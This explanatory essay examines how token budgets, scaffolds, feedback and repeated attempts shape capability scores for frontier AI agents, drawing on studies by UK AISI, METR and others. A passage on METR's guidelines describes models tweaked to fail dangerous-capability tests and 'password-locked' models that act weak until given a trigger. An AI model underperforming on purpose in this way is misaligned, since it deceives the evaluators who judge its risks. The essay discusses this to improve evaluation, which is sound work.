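# Whether frontier AI models can be evaluated when no single session shows all they can do

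## What a capability test is, and what a single session leaves out

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, governments run them to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and people cite the scores in announcements and in arguments about how fast the field is moving. Testing the chatbots of a few years ago meant asking a question and comparing the answer with a key. Current models also work as agents, which means that they pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line and checking the result of each step. An agent has no obvious stopping point, so the tester has to choose one, and a model that would have succeeded an hour later gets the same mark as a model that never could. Whether anyone can still measure the strongest ("frontier") models under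 those conditions depends first on what happens during a test.

### One test from start to finish

In one simple task, loosely based on an example in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, an AI model must fix a program whose login page lets in anyone who leaves the password blank. The task consists of an instruction to fix the flaw, a copy of the program to work on, and a criterion of success. To meet the criterion, the fixed program must reject login attempts from two scripts, one that sends an empty password and one that sends no password value at all. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a popular benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule), has 89 tasks in this general style. According to Inspect Evals' *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, each has a plain-language instruction, a sealed-off computing environment, a test script and a reference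 solution, which shows that the task can be solved.

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around it that lets it act. In one common design, ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and a command, and the scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. Commercial coding products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are also scaffolds. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, points out that these products' prompts are much longer than those of METR's general-purpose scaffolds and include advice to keep a to-do list. It also points out that each company has tuned its product to its own models.

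A session is one continuous run of the agent on one task, and several things can end it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, publishes Inspect, a widely used program for running such tests. The *Setting Limits* page of Inspect's manual covers caps on clock time, time spent working, messages, turns (calls to the model), tokens (the small pieces of text in which models read and write) and money. These limits vary widely between tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per session on their five main benchmarks and cut off slow commands after three minutes. Other published tests of the same benchmarks have stopped at a small fraction of that many tokens.

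Suppose the login agent has fixed the empty password case and has just found out why a missing password still gets through when it hits its limit. Inspect stops the agent and grades whatever is there. According to the manual, such runs nearly always count as incorrect. One script passes and one fails, but Terminal-Bench scores all or nothing, so the agent gets zero, the same score as if it had spent the whole session in the wrong file.

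Models also behave differently from run to run, so testers repeat each task and average the results. The standard for Terminal-Bench is three repetitions, or five for its leaderboard. The model's score is the average over all tasks.

Strictly speaking, a capability test scores a model together with the conditions it was tested under. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) writes the measured quantity as A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B), the expected success rate of a model M under a protocol π, given the distribution of tasks D, the information I that the solver receives, the environment E, the harness H and the budget B. Published scores tend to state M and D but omit much of the rest. Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for the benchmarks they studied, 42 gave no token budget, 47 no time limit and 57 no cap on turns. Some of those tests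 may have had no turn cap, but a reader can't tell.

It is hard to measure how much the scaffold affects a model's score. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 31.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Inspect's scaffold and 24.0% on the official leaderboard, which used a different one. The scaffold may not explain this gap, because the standard errors were 5.0 and 2.5 points and the two runs were seven weeks apart. Inspect Evals then reran a still smaller model, GPT-5 nano, with the leaderboard's scaffold. It scored 13.5%, close to the 12.4% it had scored with Inspect's scaffold and well above the leaderboard's 7.9%. At least for that model, most of the gap probably had another cause, perhaps an unannounced update by OpenAI to the model offered under that name.

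### Tokens, budgets and working memory

Testers mostly count an agent's effort in tokens. A token is often a word or part of one, and Anthropic puts it at roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude. The University of New Mexico's *LLMs don't read words. They read chunks* shows GPT-4 splitting a 51-character request for a train ticket to Tokyo into 13 tokens.

The token budget is the number of tokens an agent may use on a task before the test stops it. It runs down faster than the conversation grows, because the scaffold sends the whole conversation again at every turn. If each step of the login repair adds 2,000 tokens (a command, a page of code, an error message), the conversation is 100,000 tokens long after fifty steps, which is an ordinary length. But the model has processed 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) tokens, or 2.55 million. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the institute's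 earlier research capped cybersecurity tasks at 2.5 million tokens. That cap would end this session on the fiftieth step.

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) counts tokens differently. It gives each agent ten hours, one graphics processor and 5 million tokens, but counts each output token as two and each re-read ("cached") input token as a tenth. By that rule the fifty steps would count as perhaps a fifth as many tokens. Two tests with the same token limit can therefore allow very different amounts of work. They can also differ in whether the agent knows its limit, which it needs to know to pace itself. In *Agent in a Bottle* the agent can look up what it has left, and METR added running reminders to Claude Code and Codex for its tests.

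Another limit is the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and gives its size as 1 million tokens for the current Claude models and 200,000 for many older ones. Instructions, tool descriptions, command outputs and the model's reasoning all take up room, and accuracy falls as the window fills.

Testers get past this limit with context compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary so that the agent can continue. UK AISI's *Compaction* describes the usual setup in Inspect, which starts compacting when the input reaches 90% of the window. Under the default prompt, the summary should cover the task, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and context worth preserving. The agent may also save notes to files beforehand. Some information is always lost. If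 the summary of the login repair omits a fix that the agent tried and abandoned, the agent may well try it again. With compaction, a full window no longer ends the run. The run can continue for as long as somebody is willing to pay, so the tester decides when the session ends.

### What the login agent did not get

The most obvious thing a single session leaves out is what the agent could do with more time. A larger budget would have let it finish if it was on track to do so, and scores on many benchmarks do rise with the budget.

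A single session also leaves out what a model could do with more attempts. If an agent solves a given task with probability p each time, independently, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which testers call pass@k. With p at 20%, ten attempts give 89%. The formula applies to each task separately, so using it on an average score can mislead. One model may have a 20% chance on every task in a benchmark, while another solves a fifth of the tasks every time and the rest never. Both average 20% in single sessions, but with ten attempts per task the first would average 89% and the second would still score 20%. In practice, pass@k is useful only if someone can tell which attempts succeeded.

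Repetition can also lower the chance of success for anyone who needs an agent to succeed every time. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

What an agent can do also depends on its tools and the feedback it gets. An agent that can run the login page in a browser will notice things that an agent reading source code misses. McFadyen and colleagues ran their main benchmarks under two feedback conditions. In one, the agent could submit an answer, learn only that the test had saved it, and keep working. In the other, it learned whether the answer was right. A programmer repairing a real login page gets feedback close to the second kind, because they can check whether the page still lets the intruder in, but a scientist with a new hypothesis usually has no such check.

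A standard session also tests one agent working alone. Anthropic has described a coding system in which one agent plans, another writes the program and a third evaluates the result. The agents work over several hours and use written documents to pass the state of the work from one session to the next. A score from one agent on one task gives no direct evidence about what such a team could produce.

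In an unattended test, the agent also has nobody to help it. A person watching the login agent could have told it in one sentence to check the missing password value as well. Some agents fail tests because they stop to ask for a confirmation that will never come, which a user at the keyboard could have given in a few seconds.

### Why short limits once made sense

There were reasons for these omissions, which UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) explains. Capping token budgets kept tests affordable and comparable, and evaluators assumed that a larger budget would hardly change the result. Until recently, that assumption was mostly right. Many models lost track of where they were, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long stretches, so giving them five times the tokens mostly made their failed attempts longer.

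Even with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, UK AISI paid only about $10 for the average run and under $60 for the most expensive. Costs add up because evaluators run many tasks, repeat each one several times, and test every new model. They don't pay for this when a higher token limit doesn't improve performance.

UK AISI dates the change on cybersecurity tasks to models released from November 2025 onwards, which continued to make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. It notes that its evidence comes only from cyber tasks, and that METR's results suggest the pattern might not hold for all software work.

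The older view also shaped testers' own rules. In March 2024 METR published guidelines for capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do through prompts, tools, time, compute and repeated attempts. METR wanted a score for the full capabilities that someone could plausibly reach by improving the model after its original training, without the tester having to make every improvement first. It was considering people who might steal the model, users who might tinker with it, and developers who might tweak it to fail the specific tasks in a dangerous-capability test while keeping most of the ability.

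METR's method looks at why an agent failed. The tester first gives the model decent tools and basic training as an agent, works through its failures on practice tasks, and then runs the real test. METR sorts failures by how easy they are to fix. "Spurious" failures have an easy, general fix. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. The tester should fix these even during the real test, or count the run as a success. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a technical concept or can't compress what it has learned on a long task into the space available. The tester tries to reduce these on the practice tasks but leaves them uncorrected in the real test. The remaining category, "tradeoffs", covers habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others, and the tester may treat these as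 either spurious or real.

How this scheme classifies the login agent's failure depends on why the run stopped. METR lists "incorrect token or time limits" that stop a run too soon among the spurious failures, so a mistaken cap is a bug that the tester should fix. But if an agent runs out of tokens because it checks every step with great care, that is a tradeoff. The scheme assumes that there is a right budget and that good behaviour for an agent means getting the best expected score within it, but the guidelines contain no procedure for finding that budget. In 2024 this gap was small, because any generous budget would do for most models. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation that followed them.

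*Frontier Lag* (2026) uses the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a model does in a bare test and what it does with better prompting and tools. According to the paper, METR has found that on some agent tasks, changes in elicitation mattered much more than changes in model version.

### At least, at most, or better than

"Can this model be evaluated?" runs together questions that need different evidence.

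One success is enough to show the minimum a model can do. If the login agent repairs the page in any session, under any scaffold, then that combination of model and scaffold can repair the page, however many other sessions fail. The tester does have to rule out a scoring error or a solution that the model memorised from its training data. Short tests work well for this purpose, but they don't show whether the model could have done what it didn't manage in time.

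A claim about the most a model can do covers every budget, scaffold and trick that anyone might try, including those nobody has thought of yet. METR recognized in 2024 that if another team tried a hundred strategies, one of them might produce a large gain within a week. Its guidelines therefore ask evaluators to declare only that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. The guidelines also propose testing the evaluation procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to act weak until it sees a certain password. Ideally, the procedure should recover the hidden ability without the password. If it doesn't, a low score from the same procedure is poor evidence that any other model is weak.

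Testers can compare two models without finding the limit of what either can do, but they have to test both under equal conditions, and the result holds only for those conditions. If two agents both score zero on the login page at 2.5 million tokens, one may be a single command away from the repair while the other still has several wrong theories to work through. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide shared range. A company choosing a coding assistant may need results only for the budgets it intends to pay for. A government worried about a well-funded attacker has to look at the largest budgets, where the comparison may come out differently and testers have the fewest runs.

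## How scores rise as a model is given more compute

Testers have rarely run the same models under the same rules at both small and very large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues did so in June 2026, with twelve models and seven benchmarks in all. Their main experiment covers three successive releases each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). These six models came out between May 2025 and March 2026.

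These six models worked on five benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro test software work, FrontierMath tests expert-level mathematics, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of hard questions from many academic fields. HealthBench tests medical answers, which another AI model marks against checklists from doctors. Each model tried every task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without. The six models completed 23,880 runs in total.

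For cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues reused runs that UK AISI had made under similar rules. There were again five runs per task, all with feedback. Ten models had tried 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the agent has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Each of these runs could use up to 50 million tokens. Five models had tried The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

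The main experiment relaxed three common restrictions. Budgets were far larger than usual, context compaction let runs continue after the context window filled, and an agent could submit up to 999 answers per run. No single stretch of reasoning could exceed 16,000 tokens, so a larger budget allowed more steps but not longer reasoning before each one. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept the method simple, without techniques tailored to individual benchmarks, because they wanted a lower bound on what the models can do.

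### From single runs to a curve

A run with a large budget shows what would have happened under a smaller one. If an agent first submits a correct answer after 6 million tokens, it would have failed under a cap of 5 million. Evaluators can therefore use one set of runs to draw a capability curve, which plots a model's score against the compute allowed.

For run i, let s_i be the final score, which on most of the benchmarks is 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise. Let κ_i be the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. Then

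S_i(t) = 0 if t < κ_i, and S_i(t) = s_i if t ≥ κ_i,

and the model's capability curve is the average of S_i(t) over all its runs. Suppose that an agent tries one task five times and succeeds after 1, 2 and 6 million tokens, and twice not at all. The curve stays at zero up to 1 million tokens, rises to 20% there, to 40% at 2 million and to 60% at 6 million, and then stays flat. Over a hundred tasks the steps blur into a fairly smooth line.

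A curve made this way can never fall, because a run counts as solved from its first correct answer onwards, even if the agent later replaces that answer with a wrong one. The method also assumes that the agent would have worked in the same way under a tighter limit. In a note on ways to measure ability, METR (2026) warns that this assumption can fail if an agent plans around the budget it expects. An agent that knew it had only 1 million tokens might skip some checks and hand in a rough answer at 900,000. If so, the left-hand end of the curve is too low and the gain from extra tokens looks somewhat too large. METR says it is unclear how large the effect is in practice.

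To find out whether a curve is still rising when the test ends, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

growth rate = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log10(2)

Dividing the gain per doubling by log10(2), about 0.301, converts it into a gain per tenfold increase. If a model scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 63% at 10 million, its growth rate is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. This rate is based only on the last doubling, so the next 90 million tokens may not add 10 points.

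### What the larger budgets added

Published tests of the five main benchmarks use very different budgets, so McFadyen and colleagues worked out a typical budget for each benchmark and measured how much scores rose between that budget and their own cap. The ± figures are standard deviations across the twelve combinations of model and feedback condition. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets.

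| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
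| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The standard deviations for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are nearly as large as the average gains, so some combinations must have gained more than 20 points and others very little. The FrontierMath evidence is the thinnest in the study. Each model had ten runs at each of twelve problems, so an 11.7-point gain amounts to 14 more successes in 120 runs, and two or three problems could account for all of them. The problems are also public, so the newer models may have been trained on some of them. That would inflate their scores, although a model that had memorised an answer shouldn't need several million tokens to produce it.

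The Terminal-Bench score rose by only 1.3 points, but the budget rose by little more than a third. Per tenfold increase in budget, the Terminal-Bench curve is nearly as steep as the one for FrontierMath. On HealthBench, the score barely moved even though the budget went up more than 600-fold. According to METR's note, a single score at a reasonable budget is good enough when the curve flattens this early.

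The measured gain also depends on the starting point. Terminal-Bench limits time rather than tokens, allowing from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits into tokens by counting how many their own agents had used when time ran out, which gave a range from 932,000 to 7.3 million. They measured the gain from 7.3 million. But the median time limit is 15 minutes, so the usual stopping point for most tasks is much closer to 932,000.

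In July 2026, UK AISI published a blog post on the same research that gives a much larger improvement than the paper does, about 25% on the two software benchmarks. Most of the difference arises because the blog post's comparison runs from 1 million to 10 million tokens, which includes the steep part of the curve that the paper's comparison leaves out.

It is unclear from the blog post whether 25% means percentage points or a relative increase. The post's figure for Humanity's Last Exam, a gain of about 22% from 1 million to 5 million tokens, suggests a relative increase, because the average gain in the paper is 11.9 points from 64,000 to 5 million. The curves never fall, so the gain in points over part of that range can't exceed the gain over all of it, at least if both averages cover the same runs. On the software benchmarks, the models' average score at the caps was about two thirds, so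 a relative gain of 25% would be around 13 points, which is still ten times what a reader would expect from the Terminal-Bench row of the table.

### Which curves were still rising at the cap

McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as having plateaued if, at the token cap, the score is rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. All six models' scores were still rising faster than that on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, as were all ten models' scores on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six models had plateaued within the typical 16,000 tokens.

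The other benchmarks gave mixed results. On FrontierMath, the oldest model from each company levelled off early while the later ones mostly kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, only Opus 4.6 was still improving at 5 million tokens without feedback. With feedback, Opus 4 was too. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern by company or model age.

The threshold of one point per tenfold increase in compute is easy to cross because it amounts to only 0.3 points in the last doubling. On the smaller benchmarks, chance can determine whether a model crosses it. On FrontierMath, a single success after the halfway mark among a model's 120 runs gives a growth rate of 2.8 points per tenfold increase. On The Last Ones, one extra step in one of five runs gives 2.1. The Terminal-Bench result is more reliable because each model made 860 runs there and the results for all six models agree.

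A plateau can also come from the way the test ends. To save money, McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when another AI model judged that the agent had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. Almost every HealthBench run ended this way, so hardly any agent reached the nominal limit of 10 million tokens. The agents had stopped producing new answers under this scaffold, the only one in the main experiment. They might have continued to produce new answers under a scaffold that made them look up medical literature.

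Two models' scores levelled off on The Last Ones for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models tested, couldn't get further into the network. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off partly because it had completed most of the steps and had little left to gain. When UK AISI tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview in April 2026, its performance was still improving at 100 million tokens. The June study used a later, stronger version, which, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, completed the entire attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

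### The first evidence from cybersecurity

The capture-the-flag runs come from the March 2026 study in which UK AISI found that recent models could make use of unusually large budgets. UK AISI worked with Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. Each organisation ran some of its own private tasks, and Irregular capped attempts at 1,000 turns rather than by tokens. Older models also improved with larger budgets, but newer ones improved more and kept improving for longer as budgets grew.

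Part of that gain came from the roughly 8% of UK AISI's tasks that were solved only when the budget went from 10 to 50 million tokens. That is only about six tasks if the set was the same size as the later one of 71, but on a test of dangerous abilities the hardest few tasks can matter more than the average.

UK AISI also found that the success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Each equal gain therefore requires twice as many extra tokens as the one before. Going from 10 to 20 million tokens adds 10 million per attempt, and the next two gains of that size take another 20 million and then another 40 million. A tester who stops at any of these budgets will see scores still rising.

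Irregular proposed deciding when to stop by looking at cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose that attempts on a hard task cost $2 each with a small budget and succeed 5% of the time. A success then costs $40 on average. If a larger budget raises the cost per attempt to $10 and the success rate to 40%, a success costs $25. If a still larger budget raises them to $30 and 50%, a success costs $60, because much of the money is spent on runs that have already gone wrong. UK AISI and Irregular found in their own data that cost per success fell and then rose. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who has to pay for results, but in the example the model's success rate is still rising beyond it.

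In the March study, the two organisations couldn't say how much of the improvement came from the scaffold and how much from the models. Because they used the same type of scaffold for old and new models, they concluded that the models made a difference. They had enough runs to show that scores rose, but too few to estimate the true success rates precisely.

### What newer models do better

McFadyen and colleagues distinguish three ways a newer model can beat an older one. Reach is the share of tasks a model can solve in at least two separate runs, which rules out a single lucky success. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is how many output tokens it needs for a solution. They fitted a trend against release date for each benchmark. The figures below, converted from their regression results, are the estimated differences between the oldest and newest models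 on a task of average difficulty. "No clear change" means the trend wasn't statistically significant.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| Capture the flag | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
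| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. This fits FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam well, but cybersecurity less well, because there the newest model also needed only a quarter of the tokens. Efficiency is hard to compare between models that solve different tasks. A newer model solves harder tasks, which take more tokens, so its average can rise even if it uses fewer tokens on any given task. When McFadyen and colleagues compared only the 27 capture-the-flag tasks that every model could solve, the newest still used about 60% fewer tokens.

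The distinction matters because a test with a small budget can miss some kinds of progress. According to METR's note, if models only became more efficient, each new curve would have the same shape as the last one, shifted to the left, and the saving in tokens would be an adequate measure of progress. But some new reach appears only at the right-hand end of the curve, where budgets are largest.

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks: five that need 200,000 tokens each, three that need 2 million and two that need 20 million. An older model can solve the five shortest tasks and one of the 2-million-token tasks, and a newer model can solve all ten. With a cap of 1 million tokens per task, both score 50%. At 10 million the scores are 60% and 80%, and at 50 million they are 60% and 100%. A tester who used only the 1-million-token cap would have reported no progress between the two models.

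UK AISI notes in a footnote to its July post that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Whether newer models always gain more

UK AISI's July post states as a general finding that newer models gain more from extra compute, but the support varies by benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's curve rose between the point where it first passed 5% and the point where it flattened out. They then used Kendall's τ to compare the ranking by steepness with the ranking by release date. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs in which the newer model had the steeper curve, minus the share in which the older one did. A value of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means there is no relationship between them.

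On the capture-the-flag tasks, τ was 0.94 across ten models, close to the maximum of 1. On Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath it was 0.60. With only six models, that means the newer model had the steeper curve in 12 of 15 pairs, and a relationship at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance about one time in seven. τ was 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

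Humanity's Last Exam had one of the largest gains from extra tokens. Scores rose at about the same rate for old and new models, though the newer ones ended up higher. So scores on a benchmark can rise a lot with compute without rising faster for newer models. The main experiment covered only three models from each of two companies, so it can't establish how general any of these patterns are.

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla found similarly mixed results in other data in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper groups models by half-year of release and averages the ten best scores at each level of token use. In every period, scores eventually levelled off, and the steepness of the curves showed no consistent trend over time. On most of the benchmarks, however, scores peaked at higher token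 counts in later periods. Each curve combines different models, so a few weak models that use a great many tokens could make the right-hand end look flatter than it is for any strong model. Several of the benchmarks were also sets of exam-like questions, including Humanity's Last Exam, which give an agent less to explore than a computer network does.

One comparison in the same work suggests that a model's strength, not just its age, affects how much it gains from extra tokens. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, after training the larger one with nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per extra token. On tau2-bench, which is easier, the smaller one gained more. Each trend line is based on only three settings of reasoning effort, but the results fit the idea that extra tokens help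 most on tasks that are hard for a model but still within its ability.

### Possible reasons

The most direct explanation is that agents have become better at using each step. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repeatedly submit solutions and try to improve them, measures how much an agent's performance rises over two hours of work. On 18 tasks, it records roughly eight times as much improvement for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) as for GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). Across companies, a larger share of the later models' submissions beat their previous best. The newer GPT models also submitted more often, but newer models from other companies didn't, so more frequent submissions don't explain the improvement. Because the limit was two hours rather than a number of tokens, faster computing may also have contributed.

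Training may also have changed. Developers train models by rewarding success on practice tasks, and they limit the compute spent on each task. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that benefit from extra compute only up to the amount they practised with from models that keep improving beyond it, an ability he calls compute extrapolation. Suppose that a model never used more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task in training. Letting it use a million tokens in a test would raise its score further only if it had compute extrapolation.

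Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 were of the limited kind, and that developers began to master compute extrapolation only in the past year, perhaps just in some fields. If he is right, a cap that was more than enough for o1 could stop a current model while it is still doing useful work. But outsiders can't easily check this explanation, because they don't know how much compute developers spend on each task in training. A model might do well at 50 million tokens because it extrapolates, or because its developer has started training on much longer tasks.

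Developers have since replaced all the models in the main experiment. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on a new cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also newer than any OpenAI model in the June study. Budgets have grown too, and UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* (August 2026) reports that some frontier evaluations need hundreds of millions of tokens, more than the largest cap in the June study.

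## How the rules of a test decide what extra compute can achieve

McFadyen and colleagues drew their capability curves by letting single sessions run for longer. A tester with 10 million tokens for a task could use them in one long session or in ten fresh sessions of 1 million tokens each. Researchers call the first approach serial compute and the second parallel compute. Which approach scores higher depends on the task, the model, and seemingly minor rules, such as how many answers the agent may submit and whether it learns that an answer was wrong.

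Repeated sessions can greatly raise a weak agent's chance of solving a task at least once. If the agent solves the task with probability p in each independent session, its chance over k sessions is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that succeeds in 5% of sessions therefore has a chance of 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, over 20 sessions. But splitting a fixed token budget into more sessions makes each one shorter, which usually lowers p. Suppose an agent solves a task in 30% of its 10-million-token sessions. Ten sessions of 1 million tokens do better only if each succeeds more than about 3.5% of the time. Their combined chance is 40% if each succeeds 5% of the time, but 18% if each succeeds 2% of the time.

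The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, and its result is useful only if there is a way to identify a successful attempt. Fresh sessions of one model on one task are independent in the sense that bad luck in one doesn't affect the next. But if the model has the same misconception in every session, p is close to zero and repetition hardly helps. Attempts within a single session aren't independent, because the agent can see what it has already tried. This may help it avoid repeating a failed approach, or it may keep it stuck on variations of its first idea.

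Recognising the right answer is often the harder condition to meet. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) reports results for Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, on short programming problems. A single attempt was correct 78.2% of the time. With 50 attempts per problem and a perfect judge to pick a correct program whenever there was one, the score rose by 6.2 points to 84.4%. Picking a program by running the candidates, which doesn't require an answer key, raised it by only 2.6 points to 80.8%.

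A grader's mistakes also add up over repeated attempts. An AI grader that wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers would pass about 40% of the tasks a model can't solve if the model gets ten attempts at each. McFadyen and colleagues checked the grader they used for Humanity's Last Exam and found that it accepted one wrong answer out of 2,186. At that rate, ten attempts would produce a false success at most 0.5% of the time.

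### Being told that an answer is wrong

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points when the agent learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. With feedback, the score rose from about 24% to just under 50%. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, so the agent couldn't reach that score by trying each option in turn.

Without feedback, 98% of the runs ended because the agent kept repeating the same answer. An agent that knows its answer is wrong has a reason to look for another one. Agents needed about 13 submissions to get most of the gain. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, at 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether the agent eventually succeeded. This may be partly because agents can run code to check some of their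 own work in Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath.

The largest effect, 25.2 points, appeared where such feedback is hardest to get in practice. It shows that the models could often produce a correct answer eventually, but a user who didn't already know the answer could rarely have picked it out.

Giving credit for the best of many submissions can therefore overstate a model's practical value, just as a short session can understate its ability. In a further analysis of the runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer. This lowered the results on most benchmarks, and it lowered them most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models stayed with a correct answer once they had it, and the stricter scoring cost nothing. (That can only be true of the last answer, because first answers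 there scored 12.7 points below the best ones.)

The findings on long and short sessions didn't depend on the scoring rule. In a small pilot, having another language model choose among the submitted answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. Readers of published scores often can't tell which rule applied, because 28 of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked didn't state how many submissions a session allowed.

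### One long session or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also used the same runs to compare serial and parallel compute. They split a total budget of B tokens equally among k sessions and counted a task as solved if any session reached a correct answer within B/k tokens. The table compares one session with ten at the largest total budget for each benchmark. The last column gives the total budget at which ten short sessions began to do better than one long session.

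| Benchmark | One long session | Ten short sessions | Ten do better from (total tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam give the agent a question and no tools, so it loses little by starting again. On the other three benchmarks, the agent works in an environment with files and programs, which it has to explore again in every new session. Ten sessions do better than one only when each is long enough for the agent to get past this exploration.

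The 28-point gain on HealthBench is probably overstated. For this comparison, an answer passed if it scored at least 0.38 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. When McFadyen and colleagues compared their grader with two stronger models, its errors had a standard deviation of 0.24. They argue that the errors cancel out because they go up as often as down, which is true of an average, but with ten attempts a task passes as soon as a grading error lifts one answer over the threshold. Nobody has measured how much of the gain comes from such errors.

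On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget into short sessions. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 even did worse with ten short sessions than with one long one. A test of many short attempts can therefore make an older model look closer to its successor than it would in one long session. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because there were so few models and problems.

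### Tests that allow too little work

METR staff argue more broadly, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs* on the blog joelbkr, that many benchmarks don't allow agents adequate labour. They consider labour adequate when an agent can spend tokens until its performance levels off or, if cost matters, until it has spent more than a person would on the same task.

Their main example is METR's own *RE-Bench*, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering, with 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts for comparison. METR originally found that the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per problem. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents' scores kept rising as the METR staff added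 more samples. The staff had expected the scores to level off quickly, because models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed so clumsy.

Those samples were separate attempts. In a footnote, the joelbkr post acknowledges that performance within a single attempt typically levels off, even on a logarithmic time scale. But a simple scaffold could run many attempts in sequence and keep the best, so one long session would show the same improvement. The scaffold can identify the best attempt because an agent on RE-Bench can usually see its score while it works. The argument is much weaker for tasks without a visible score.

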